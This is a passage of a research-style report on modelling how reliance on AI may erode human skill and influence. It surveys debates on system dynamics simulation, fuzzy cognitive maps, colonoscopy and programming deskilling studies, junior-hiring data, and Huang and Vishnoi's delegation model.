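Coyle's strongest argument, already in the 1999 paper, is that a model's result can depend heavily on how the modeller combines vague influences. Suppose a company's orders depend on customer satisfaction, quality and price, and each of these is bad enough to halve them. If the modeller multiplies the three effects, the company gets one eighth of its normal orders. If only the worst factor counts, it gets half, which is four times as much. Coyle had seen models that multiplied as many as ten such factors. With ten, the two methods differ by a factor of about 500.

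Citizens' leverage over the state raises the same difficulty. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, citizens score 0.8 for the power of their votes, 0.5 for their ability to organize and 0.1 for their ability to strike. Their overall leverage is 0.04 if the scores multiply, 0.1 if the weakest source sets the limit, and 0.8 if the strongest is enough on its own. A modeller has to choose one of these rules to run a simulation, but can draw the diagram without choosing.

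Coyle's main case is a 1977 model of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilization. It represented a theory that Maya rulers met threats to their prestige by building more monuments, which took workers away from farming, caused hunger and prompted still more building. Coyle thinks the diagram was useful because it showed that the theory could explain a collapse. To run the simulation, however, the modellers needed numbers such as the period over which rulers averaged their monument building. They chose 75 years, for which Coyle sees no evidence. In the simulation, about three million people died within ten years and practically no Maya remained by around 820 AD, although millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

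Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, replied that simulation nearly always adds value, even when the data are poor and the variables soft. Because people can test a simulation formally, they can draw more reliable conclusions about behaviour and policy from it than from a diagram. The Maya model arguably supports this view too. Its absurd result was a sign that the theory, the numbers or both were wrong. Nobody would have noticed the problem from the diagram, where the loop looked plausible.

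They also argue that when the uncertainty is too great for a firm conclusion, a simulation can still show what information would make one possible. In the equation for the two offices, for example, delegation without delays runs away if *r* is larger than *b* and levels off if it is smaller, so a researcher needs to know which is larger but can leave their exact values for later. Homer and Oliva recommend simulation whenever the stakes are significant and time and budget permit.

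Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, agreed with much of this, but still thought that adding numbers might not be worth the effort in many cases. Where a model combines several poorly understood relationships, he thought the risk of being misled probably outweighs any benefit. He also complained that both sides were relying largely on personal experience and anecdote. The 1999 paper mentions one set of data, from a consultancy, suggesting that quantitative models gave more insight than diagrams did. But the consultants themselves claimed these insights, and their clients might already have known them.

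For models of disempowerment, Homer and Oliva's argument is stronger when the model is small and its variables are countable things, such as tasks, trained staff or tax receipts. Coyle's warning applies to models that multiply trust, legitimacy and leverage, and especially to any dates they produce. A modeller could reasonably simulate such a system to learn which assumptions matter, but not publish the year in which it passes the point of no return.

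Homer later proposed a compromise, based on the grading of evidence in medicine, in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. A model earns an "A" if it has strong evidence for its structure, matches historical data well, and can be reliably tested. A diagram can earn a "B" at best because it can't be formally tested, and work without strong support for either structure or behaviour gets a "C". Homer adds that a simulation without enough evidence may be no more reliable than a well-developed diagram. The maps of disempowerment would probably get a "C" for now, since researchers have measured so few of their links.

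### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A common semi-quantitative method is the fuzzy cognitive map, a causal diagram whose arrows have strengths as well as signs. It has several versions, and a simple one works as follows.

1. Experts choose the variables and draw the arrows.
2. They give each arrow a weight between −1 and 1, often by translating words such as "weak" or "strong" into numbers.
3. Every variable starts at 0, which stands for today's level, and can move between −1 and 1.
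4. In each round, the analyst multiplies the previous value of each cause by the weight of its arrow and adds up the results for each variable. Any total beyond −1 or 1 is cut back to that limit.
5. The analyst repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, start to cycle or reach the ends of the scale.

The diagram of the office has three variables and four arrows. Suppose experts give −0.8 to the arrow from delegation to skill, −0.5 to the one from skill to delegation, 0.5 to the one from delegation to noticed errors, and −0.4 to the one from noticed errors to delegation. Cheaper AI adds a constant push of 0.2 to delegation. The three calculations in each round are then

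delegation = 0.2 − 0.5 × skill − 0.4 × errors

skill = −0.8 × delegation

errors = 0.5 × delegation

with the previous round's values on the right-hand side.

| Round | Delegation | Skill | Noticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.200 | −0.160 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.240 | −0.160 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.240 | −0.192 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.248 | −0.192 | 0.120 |
| Final | 0.250 | −0.200 | 0.125 |

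In round 3, for example, delegation is 0.2 + 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.24, because lower skill adds 0.08 and noticed errors subtract 0.04. Together, the two loops turn a push of 0.20 into a rise of 0.25. If managers reacted twice as strongly to errors, with a weight of −0.8, delegation would settle at 0.20, and the balancing loop would exactly cancel the reinforcing one. The method is best used for comparisons like this, which show what the experts' own judgements imply about which change would help more.

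The 0.25 has no unit, so it does not mean that the office delegates 25% more. Coyle met the same problem when he considered rating a company's ability to carry out its contingency plans from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 might mean that the company could carry out half the plans, or that it could half carry out all of them. Even then, it would be unclear which half, or what half a plan would be. Each score on a scale for a vague quantity needs to be tied to something observable.

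The result can also depend on the rules of calculation. Since no weight in this map can exceed 1, the loop through skill can never return a larger change than it received, and even a slight reaction to errors is enough to prevent runaway growth. Experts who believed their office resembled office A would have no way to express that in the map. Other versions of the method add each variable's previous value to its new total, which makes the variable behave like a stock. Under that rule, with the same weights and the same push, delegation reaches the top of the scale in the fifth round. Experts on office work have no particular reason to prefer either rule, so an analyst should try several and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

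### Maps made in workshops and by language models

Many recent projects use diagrams to gather knowledge from people who each see part of a system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. They chose one entry, Avola, a program that applies the written welfare rules and helps caseworkers judge who is eligible. Eight people from the city administration, civil society organizations and municipal ombudsmen's offices took part in the study, which combined interviews, surveys and mapping workshops.

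The researchers used the maps in a safety analysis that traces who controls a process, what feedback they receive and how that control could fail. This method differs from a causal loop diagram but is used to find a similar weakness, where a correction never reaches the person who could act on it. With the participants' help, the researchers identified hazards they could not have found from the register alone, including denial of benefits, declining system performance and people being unable to contest wrongful decisions.

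The study supports the modest claim that people with different positions can fill gaps in one another's picture of a system. It does not estimate how often the hazards occur. The researchers did not invite the program's developers or welfare applicants, though ombudsmen and civil society groups were there to represent the applicants' interests. Avola applies rules that people wrote, so the findings may not carry over to systems that learn from data.

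Language models can now draft causal loop diagrams. In *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra*, Reinholtz (2025) used a series of prompts to have OpenAI's o3 model extract a diagram of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of how close-knit groups suppress doubts and make bad decisions. The diagram was better than those of 43 graduate students and matched an instructor's benchmark, and each run took less than 15 minutes. Newer models are more capable than o3, so speed and basic competence are unlikely to be the main obstacles.

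The comparison measures how well a model turns a known theory into arrows. Groupthink is a famous theory, and o3's training data probably included many accounts of it. Matching one instructor's diagram also doesn't show whether the causal claims are true, because that diagram represents Janis's theory, not observations of real groups. A model that drafted a map of disempowerment from the existing literature could reproduce its arguments accurately and still omit any balancing loops that the literature overlooks.

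Reinholtz's system can also turn a diagram into a simulation and adjust its loops and parameters until the output matches a target pattern. The same language model finds that pattern in texts and on the web, so a good match is weak evidence that the simulation is right. Human experts review the work at checkpoints, and Reinholtz treats their judgement as decisive. A harder test would give the language model unpublished interviews about an unfamiliar organization, compare the arrows it draws with those of several experts working independently, and then check the disputed arrows against what the organization did next.

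## How can AI assistance erode the skills an organization needs?

The skill-loss loop is easier to test than the other loops said to weaken human influence, because researchers can take the AI away and see how well people do without it. It also resembles a loop in factories that system dynamics researchers described more than twenty years ago and called the capability trap.

### The capability trap

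Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why companies so often abandon improvement methods that work. Firms that committed to Total Quality Management, for example, outperformed their competitors, yet fewer than 10% of the Fortune 1000 had a well-developed programme. After more than a dozen case studies, they concluded that failure came largely from how people under pressure divide their time and had little to do with the method a company chose.

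In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on capability, which is how much each hour produces. Capability is a stock. Training, maintenance and fixing the causes of defects add to it, while wear, staff turnover and outdated procedures reduce it. An hour of overtime raises output once, while an hour of improvement can raise the output of every later hour after a delay, from a few months for simple machinery to several years for product development.

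When people have no spare time left, extra production has to come out of improvement. That cut sets off two loops:

output shortfall → (+) pressure to produce → (−) time for improvement → (−) time for production → (+) output → (−) output shortfall

output shortfall → (+) pressure to produce → (−) time for improvement → (+) capability → (+) output → (−) output shortfall

The upper loop, which Repenning and Sterman call "Shortcuts", has three minus links, so it is balancing. It closes the shortfall immediately. The lower loop, "Reinvestment", has two minus links, so it is reinforcing. It takes effect later because capability doesn't drop as soon as someone skips maintenance.

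Suppose each member of a team works 40 hours a week, with 30 hours for production and 10 for improvement. Capability starts at 100, which means one unit of output per hour, and changes as follows:

capability next month = 0.95 × capability this month + 0.5 × weekly hours of improvement.

With ten hours of improvement, gains and losses cancel and output stays at 30 units per person per week. Team A then moves six hours from improvement to production, and team B moves five hours the other way.

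| Month | Team A: capability | Team A: output | Team B: capability | Team B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 36.0 | 100 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 91 | 32.9 | 107 | 26.8 |
| 6 | 84 | 30.3 | 113 | 28.3 |
| 12 | 72 | 26.1 | 123 | 30.7 |
| 24 | 58 | 20.7 | 135 | 33.9 |

Repenning and Sterman call the first pattern better-before-worse and the second worse-before-better. A manager who compared the teams after six months would pick the team that later does worse.

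The table leaves out the reinforcing loop because each team's hours stay fixed. Suppose that when output slips below 30 in month 7, team A's managers move the last four hours of improvement time into production. Output rises to 32.8, but it is below 30 again by month 9, with no improvement time left to cut. If team A instead kept its 36 hours of production for a year and then returned to the original split, output would drop at once from 26.1 to 21.7 and take about 15 months to get back to 26.1.

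Landry and Sterman, in *The Capability Trap*, point out an asymmetry that makes decline more likely than improvement. Extra production necessarily takes time from improvement, but when higher capability frees time, managers may cut staff or raise targets instead of putting that time back into improvement.

Landry and Sterman also extend the theory from machinery to systems that depend mainly on people's knowledge and motivation, such as foster care, schools and hospitals. For example, a former head of Washington's transit system recalled that two-thirds of the staff would miss a safety training session because their managers wanted them for something more important. Landry and Sterman present these cases as a reason for further research and do not claim to have proved that the trap caused them. They also warn that other loops can cause a downward spiral. An electricity company that loses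 customers may raise prices to cover its fixed costs and then lose more customers, even if it hasn't neglected its capability.

### Why managers blame the workers

People could escape the trap if they understood it, but the results they see tend to mislead them. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee and suspects that staff are slacking. Under pressure from the manager, staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours of extra output, concludes that staff had been holding back, and overestimates the effect of the pressure on effort by a factor of three. When capability later declines, the obvious explanation to the manager is that staff are slacking again.

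*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) bases its theory of this mistake largely on fieldwork in one division of a US carmaker. The fieldwork included 64 interviews with 56 people about two programmes under the same executive. One cut manufacturing time from about fifteen days to less than one. The other, a new process for developing products, missed most of its goals. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers, while engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools. Repenning and Sterman chose the two programmes because their results differed sharply and built the theory from them, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

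### What changes when the shortcut is AI

AI saves time on many tasks, but not all. Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems* reviews a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14%, and by 34% among novices and low-skilled agents. In another study, programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a simple web server in less than half the usual time. An organization could use the hours it saves for training, but by Landry and Sterman's asymmetry, that will happen only if somebody decides to do it.

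Lost practice is harder to see in office work than in a factory, where improvement is a separate activity that someone has to cancel. Office workers get much of their practice from the work itself. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the effortful parts of a task are part of how skill forms, so an assistant that takes them over by default also removes the chance to learn. A firm could therefore keep all its training courses and still lose practice. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary by a university professor, gives the hypothetical example of two junior analysts who hand in indistinguishable memos, one written with a lot of AI help and one without. Their supervisor cannot tell which analyst learned more.

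People also need skill to check what the AI produces. Brookings reports that in an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, performance fell by about 19 percentage points when people used AI on a task it couldn't solve correctly. The result shows that people can follow a confident wrong answer when they don't recognize it as wrong, although these consultants hadn't lost any skill.

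*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and academic staff at a German institute, conducted over six months as their use of ChatGPT grew. In the last survey, participants solved 48% of the most complex problems correctly, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, some of whom changed between surveys, and there was no comparison group, so the results cannot show that AI weakened anyone's checking.

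In the earlier office example, managers limited delegation by taking tasks back when they noticed errors. But noticing errors may take the same skill that delegation erodes. If so, this balancing loop would weaken as the reinforcing loop ran, and reported errors might fall only because fewer people could spot them.

Managers could also repeat the carmaker's mistake with AI. Suppose a team gets an AI assistant and produces the equivalent of six more hours of work per person per week. Two of those hours come from faster drafting, and four come from skimming the drafts and no longer coaching new colleagues. The managers will probably credit the assistant with all six. When mistakes surface a year later, the managers may blame careless staff and give the assistant more of the work.

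Junior hiring adds the longest delay. If it takes ten years to become a senior engineer, a firm that halves its junior hiring today will still have the usual number of people ready for promotion for most of the next decade. Brookings adds that the problem is worse when a whole industry cuts junior hiring. One firm can hire experienced people from its competitors, but if every firm stops training juniors, there will eventually be no experienced people to hire.

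### Where the comparison with factories fails

Unlike a neglected machine, AI systems have been getting better. In the example of team A, suppose that AI raised output per hour by just over 3% a month. Output would never fall, even though the staff's own capability would drop by more than a quarter in the first year and by more than 40% in two. This is not strictly a capability trap, because output doesn't decline after it improves. Instead, the team would have become dependent on the AI, and it would find out only if the AI failed. After two years, an outage would leave it producing about 21 units, compared with the original 30.

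This is closer to Forrester's older idea of "shifting the burden to the intervener", in which an outsider steps in to help and the system gradually loses the ability to cope by itself. Landry and Sterman trace the capability trap to this idea. Whether this loss is a problem depends on how reliable the helper is and whose interests it serves.

Some lost skills also turn out not to matter much. Early programmers had to write extremely economical code because memory was scarce. Cheap hardware removed the need, and the craft survives mainly in niches such as graphics and scientific computing. Brookings presents this as a warning about lost innovation, but it could equally illustrate a skill that faded because most people had stopped needing it. Modellers should therefore treat doing a task and judging whether someone else has done it well as separate skills, since an organization might safely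 lose one and still need the other. But people have usually learned to judge the work by doing it.

### What happened to the endoscopists

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced ENDO-AID, an Olympus system that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the same doctors worked with or without the system depending on the date of the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

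Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so the drop may have other causes. The later patients were younger and more often male, and the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, still lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

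A Norwegian trial has since suggested the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with Medtronic's GI Genius, and finally without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

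| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, which would reconcile the two results. They tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This would matter a good deal for a model, because a temporary effect would not take years to repair. If a drop appears within three months in people with decades of experience, and disappears soon after the AI does, it looks more like a change in how closely they watch the screen than a decline in their stock of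 skill.

The Norwegian trial is inconclusive, however. The inexperienced doctors gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a moderate decline. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but ordinary learning over those three years may also have hidden a loss.

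Even a temporary drop in doctors' skill could make AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in some of those trials alternated between working with and without AI, part of that advantage could have come from doing worse on the days without it. This is the skill loop's link from lower human skill to a greater advantage for AI, which had been only an assumption in the map. A hospital that saw the larger gap would have more reason to keep the AI on all the time.

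### People who are still learning

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern skills that people already had, but AI assistance may also keep people from acquiring skills in the first place. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to work with or without AI during a learning task. On a later test without AI, those who had used it scored 17% lower, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

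Random assignment makes it likely that the AI caused the average difference. Participants who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to do so, and less able or less interested people may have been more likely to delegate. The experiment supports the link from AI use to weaker learning, but the developers with AI weren't significantly faster, so it doesn't show the short-run gain that makes the capability trap tempting. It also provides little evidence about whether the developers would have caught up with a few more weeks of work.

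*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* explains why such gaps are hard to fill. Data on how people use AI at work come mostly from those who already have the relevant skills, and don't record whether anyone's ability changes. Controlled studies of learning mostly involve students and novices, and don't follow them into years of ordinary work. The same person can be both a skilled worker and a learner, such as an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar library. To estimate how fast people gain and lose skills, researchers would need to follow the same people from training into their jobs and test them without AI along the way.

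### Tools that preserve or build skill

Whether people lose skill seems to depend partly on how the work is divided between them and the tool. Crowston and Bolici describe a decision support system by Schemmer and colleagues that maintains users' skill by giving advice but leaving the final decision to them. Arnold and colleagues built a system whose interface showed how experts organize their knowledge and explained its advice, and novices who used it became more skilled. A diagram therefore needs both a negative path from AI use to skill, through lost practice, and a positive one, through what people learn from the tool.

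Much of the wider literature is less informative about skill loss than it looks, because "deskilling" can mean either that a job demands less skill or that workers lose skill. Crowston and Bolici use the word when a tool lets novices perform like experts. By that standard most of the studies they review show deskilling, but the novices may have lost no skill. Their example of upskilling has the same limitation. In a study of 40 agents selling credit cards, an AI system made the first calls for half of them so that they could concentrate on promising customers. The best agents were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest. The remaining work rewarded skill more, but the agents didn't necessarily become more skilled.

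A chatbot that acted as a patient tutor could in principle build skill on a large scale. Brookings accepts this but doubts that the tools people use work this way, since students ask for answers and a company whose chatbot refused would lose them to a competitor. The evidence is the author's experience with students. If it is right, the competition to delegate would also shape how AI tools are designed, and a school or employer that wanted a tutor would have to insist on one.

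### Are fewer people entering the professions?

The employment data cover far more people but are less direct evidence about skill. Brookings cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who used payroll records covering millions of US workers. They found that since generative AI became widely available, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 16% in relative terms, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has stayed stable. In an August 2026 update, they put employment of young workers in those jobs 19% below that of their peers. Hosseini and Lichtinger, with data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms, found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior hiring sharply compared with firms that did not, mostly without laying juniors off, while senior employment barely changed.

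AI isn't the only possible cause. Young people are often the first to suffer when companies freeze hiring, and generative AI spread just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. The comparison between firms helps account for shocks that hit every employer alike, but it helps less if early adopters of AI were also under the most pressure to cut costs or had previously hired the most juniors.

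Even if AI caused the whole decline, organizations might not run short of experts, because they may need fewer of them and some young people may learn the work elsewhere. To project a shortage from the hiring data, a modeller needs at least three numbers that the hiring studies do not provide: how many juniors normally become experts, how long that takes, and how many experts an organization will need once AI does more of the work.

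### From individuals to institutions

Researchers have measured changes in what individuals can do without AI, with mixed results. The claim that whole organizations are losing competence rests mostly on inference. For example, in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM, the management researcher Janet Rafner warns that unchecked deskilling can erode organizations' capacity, but this is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

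An organization's ability also depends on more than its employees' individual skills. A hospital whose doctors find fewer adenomas without AI may still find more in total when they use it. It could also require a second opinion in difficult cases, or have some doctors keep practicing without AI so they are prepared when the system fails. Conversely, a firm with capable employees may be unable to run a process if nobody knows how its parts fit together. Institutional competence therefore can't be measured by adding up the results of individual tests, and needs its own measures.

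The closest thing to direct evidence is a case that Crowston and Bolici take from Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. A company relied for years on software that automated much of its accounting, until neither its accountants nor the company as a whole could carry out one of its accounting processes without it. The loss became apparent when the company switched to a less automated product, which disrupted its work. If it had kept the old software, it would have continued to produce its accounts as usual. The case covers only one company, and the software was not generative AI.

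## When does reliance on AI become self-sustaining?

A company can depend on a tool and still be free to give it up. Reliance locks in only if the same people, with the same tool and the same work, would settle into heavy use from one starting point and light use from another. The accounting company's story cannot show whether its reliance was locked in, because nobody observed the company from a different starting point. A model can test for lock-in by simulating the same person from different starting points.

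Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built such a model with two stocks. Skill, *s*, measures how well a person does a kind of task alone, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible work. Delegation, *p*, is the share of those tasks the person hands to AI. The AI has a fixed skill, *a*, on the same scale. Work done with skill *s* has an expected error of (1 − *s*)², so a person with a skill of 0.4 has an error of 0.36, and an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The two stocks change at these rates:

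change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

change in *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) is learning from practice. It grows with the share of tasks people do themselves and shrinks as they have less left to learn. The term Δ*ps* is forgetting, which grows with delegation and with how much skill people have, and Δ sets its strength. In the second equation, delegation rises when the AI makes smaller errors than the person and falls when it makes larger ones. The number κ sets how quickly people react. The factors in front of the brackets keep both stocks between 0 and 1.

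### Fixed and adaptive delegation

Suppose an employer fixes the share of tasks that go to AI. Skill then settles where learning and forgetting cancel out, at

*s* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*).

With Huang and Vishnoi's default of Δ = 2, a person's skill settles at 0.82 if they delegate 10% of tasks, 0.54 if they delegate 30%, and 0.33 if they delegate half. Their starting skill doesn't affect these levels, as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1. Delegation lowers skill, but skill recovers if the employer reduces delegation.

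When people choose for themselves how much to delegate, the second equation completes a feedback loop in which more delegation lowers skill and lower skill raises delegation. The system then has two stable end states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A saddle point lies between them, where both rates of change are zero but most small disturbances grow. It corresponds to the lowest point on the ridge in the landscape with two valleys.

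With the paper's defaults (*a* = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), the saddle point is at a skill of 0.5 and delegation of one third. A person there is exactly as good as the AI, so they have no reason to change how much they delegate, and they practise just enough to maintain their skill. The basin boundary runs through this point and never slopes downward, so the more skill people have, the more they can delegate without their reliance becoming self-sustaining.

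### Two people with the same skill

Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the model with a person who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. Learning outweighs forgetting at first, by 0.42 to 0.24, so skill rises. But the AI is still better than the person, so delegation rises too.

The boundary determines which of the two prevails. Near the saddle point it is almost a straight line with a slope of about 0.96, and at a skill of 0.4 it lies at a delegation of roughly 0.24. This person starts above it and should therefore end up with no skill. Solving the equations step by step confirms this, and also shows that a second person with the same skill who starts at a delegation of 0.20 moves toward the other outcome.

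| Time | Skill, starting at 30% | Delegation | Skill, starting at 20% | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

The estimate of 0.24 and the numbers in the table follow from Huang and Vishnoi's equations and default settings, but they are not the paper's own figures. The unit of time is arbitrary. The paper plots errors from the first of these starting points under the heading "Short-run gains and long-run losses", which agrees with the table. That pattern alone would not prove that the person ends up without skill, because in this model AI users eventually do worse than people who never used AI even if they keep their skill.

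During the first unit of time, both people become more skilled and delegate more. The first person's skill then peaks at about 0.43, when delegation reaches about 40%, and starts to fall. Rising skill therefore does not show that a path is safe. A manager would also need to know how much each person delegates, how fast that is rising and where the boundary lies. If an employer had held the first person's delegation at 30%, their skill would have climbed from 0.4 to 0.54.

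The low-skill state also shows hysteresis. People in this model delegate less only when they are better than the AI. At the start, the first person would have cut back if the AI's skill had been just under 0.4. By time 10, the AI's skill would have to be below 0.11. But if the AI were removed at that point, the person's skill would return to 0.4 in about 2.2 units of time. The person can still learn quickly, but stays dependent because the AI is always better at the next task.

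### Why better AI makes the low-skill state easier to reach

Huang and Vishnoi prove that making AI more capable never raises the boundary at any level of skill, and that a capable enough AI lowers it to zero. Better AI outperforms more people, and by a wider margin, so delegation rises faster and for longer.

For example, raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the saddle point to a delegation of 18%. Since the boundary never slopes downward, it is at most 18% for someone with a skill of 0.4, such as the second person in the table. That person delegated 20% and was safe with the weaker AI, but would lose all skill with the stronger one.

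With better AI, the loss can also take longer to show. The first person's expected error at the start is 0.33 with AI and 0.36 without it. After one unit of time with AI, it is 0.30, but a similar person who had worked alone would be at 0.22. Huang and Vishnoi show that AI users fall behind for good no later than when an unaided learner becomes as good as the AI, and a better AI takes longer to match.

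This result depends on the generous assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually reaches a skill of 1 and so overtakes any AI that is less than perfect. In a job where the AI is better than most people could ever become, those who delegate may lose their skill without producing worse work.

In one variant, the AI's skill rises over time towards 1. Huang and Vishnoi say that the final outcome still depends on the starting point, but their equations imply that this holds only temporarily. As the AI approaches perfection, the set of starting points from which people keep their skill shrinks to nothing. Everyone who delegates even slightly ends up fully dependent, though this may take a very long time, and the work is by then nearly perfect.

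### Moving the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi consider several interventions, each of which works in this model if it moves the boundary or moves people to the safe side of it.

- **A cost on delegation.** An organization could add friction to AI use, or reward practice. With the default settings, a cost equal to an error of 0.11 makes the AI look no better than a person with a skill of 0.4. The boundary at that skill rises from about 0.24 to 0.43, so the person who starts at 30% is now safe.
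- **A penalty for AI-written work.** If a teacher detects such work some of the time and marks it more harshly, delegation becomes less attractive. Under the paper's penalty, the teacher would have to catch 44% of it to have the same effect as the cost of 0.11.
- **Quicker retreat.** People could learn to cut back sharply whenever they do better than the AI. This enlarges the safe region, but only for people who are already better than the AI. The first person in the table never is, so the rule would not change that path at all.
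- **Practice first.** If the first person worked alone until reaching a skill of 0.5, which takes about 0.74 units of time, and then began delegating 30%, the starting point would be just below the boundary of one third.

Having people practice before they get access to AI looks attractive because it needs no permanent restriction. But the benefit would disappear if a better AI arrived soon afterwards and lowered the boundary again.

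### What the equations take for granted

Huang and Vishnoi's model has two stable end states for every AI skill between 0 and 1 and for any positive Δ and κ. No data about people could make it produce only one, so this result comes from the model's structure and is not a finding about AI users.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, reliance becomes self-sustaining mainly because people keep delegating more as long as the AI is even slightly better, and stop only when they have handed over everything. In practice, an office worker might let AI write the routine letters it is better at and keep the difficult ones that she writes better herself. Huang and Vishnoi allow the AI's performance to vary, but they average it into a single number, so nobody in the model can choose which tasks to hand over.

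In the model, if people learn from reading the AI's output, they keep some skill even when they delegate everything. For instance, if learning from AI is half as strong as forgetting, an AI with a skill of 0.5 would leave them with a skill of 0.17. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that some ways of working with AI have preserved learning, so this learning may be substantial. People may also overrate the AI, in which case more of them end up in the low-skill state. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks.

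Nobody has yet fitted the model to data from real people. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to do so and demonstrate the method on invented data. Researchers would need to record how much each person delegates and test everyone on randomly chosen tasks without AI, since people left to choose would probably pick tasks they are good at. A survey at one point in time would not be enough. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the association between heavy AI use and weaker critical thinking does not establish that skill declined. Huang and Vishnoi's equations would produce this association even if nobody had lost any skill, because less skilled people have more reason to delegate. It would be evidence against the model if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

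### What if people plan ahead?

The people in Huang and Vishnoi's model look only at how well they and the AI are doing now. Someone who saw the decline coming might hold back. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, study a decision-maker who foresees the whole path and chooses AI use to maximize output over time, with later output counting for less. A worker's output is

output = (1 − *u*) × skill + *u* × (α + β × skill − γ*u*),

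where *u* is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1. The number α is what the AI contributes whoever uses it, β is how much its contribution depends on the worker's skill, and γ makes each further step less rewarding because workers delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards the worker's full potential multiplied by (1 − *u*), covering half the remaining distance every 2.3 years under the paper's usual settings.

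Suppose α, β, γ and the worker's potential all equal 1. The worker discounts the future at 10% a year, which suits someone planning a ten-year career. A manager who expects to leave in three years discounts it at 33%. Caosun and Aral's formulas then give these results. The last column is the worker's future output, discounted at the worker's 10% rate.

| Who decides | AI use | Output at first | Output in the long run | Total for the worker |
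|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Worker | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| Manager | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 9.97 |

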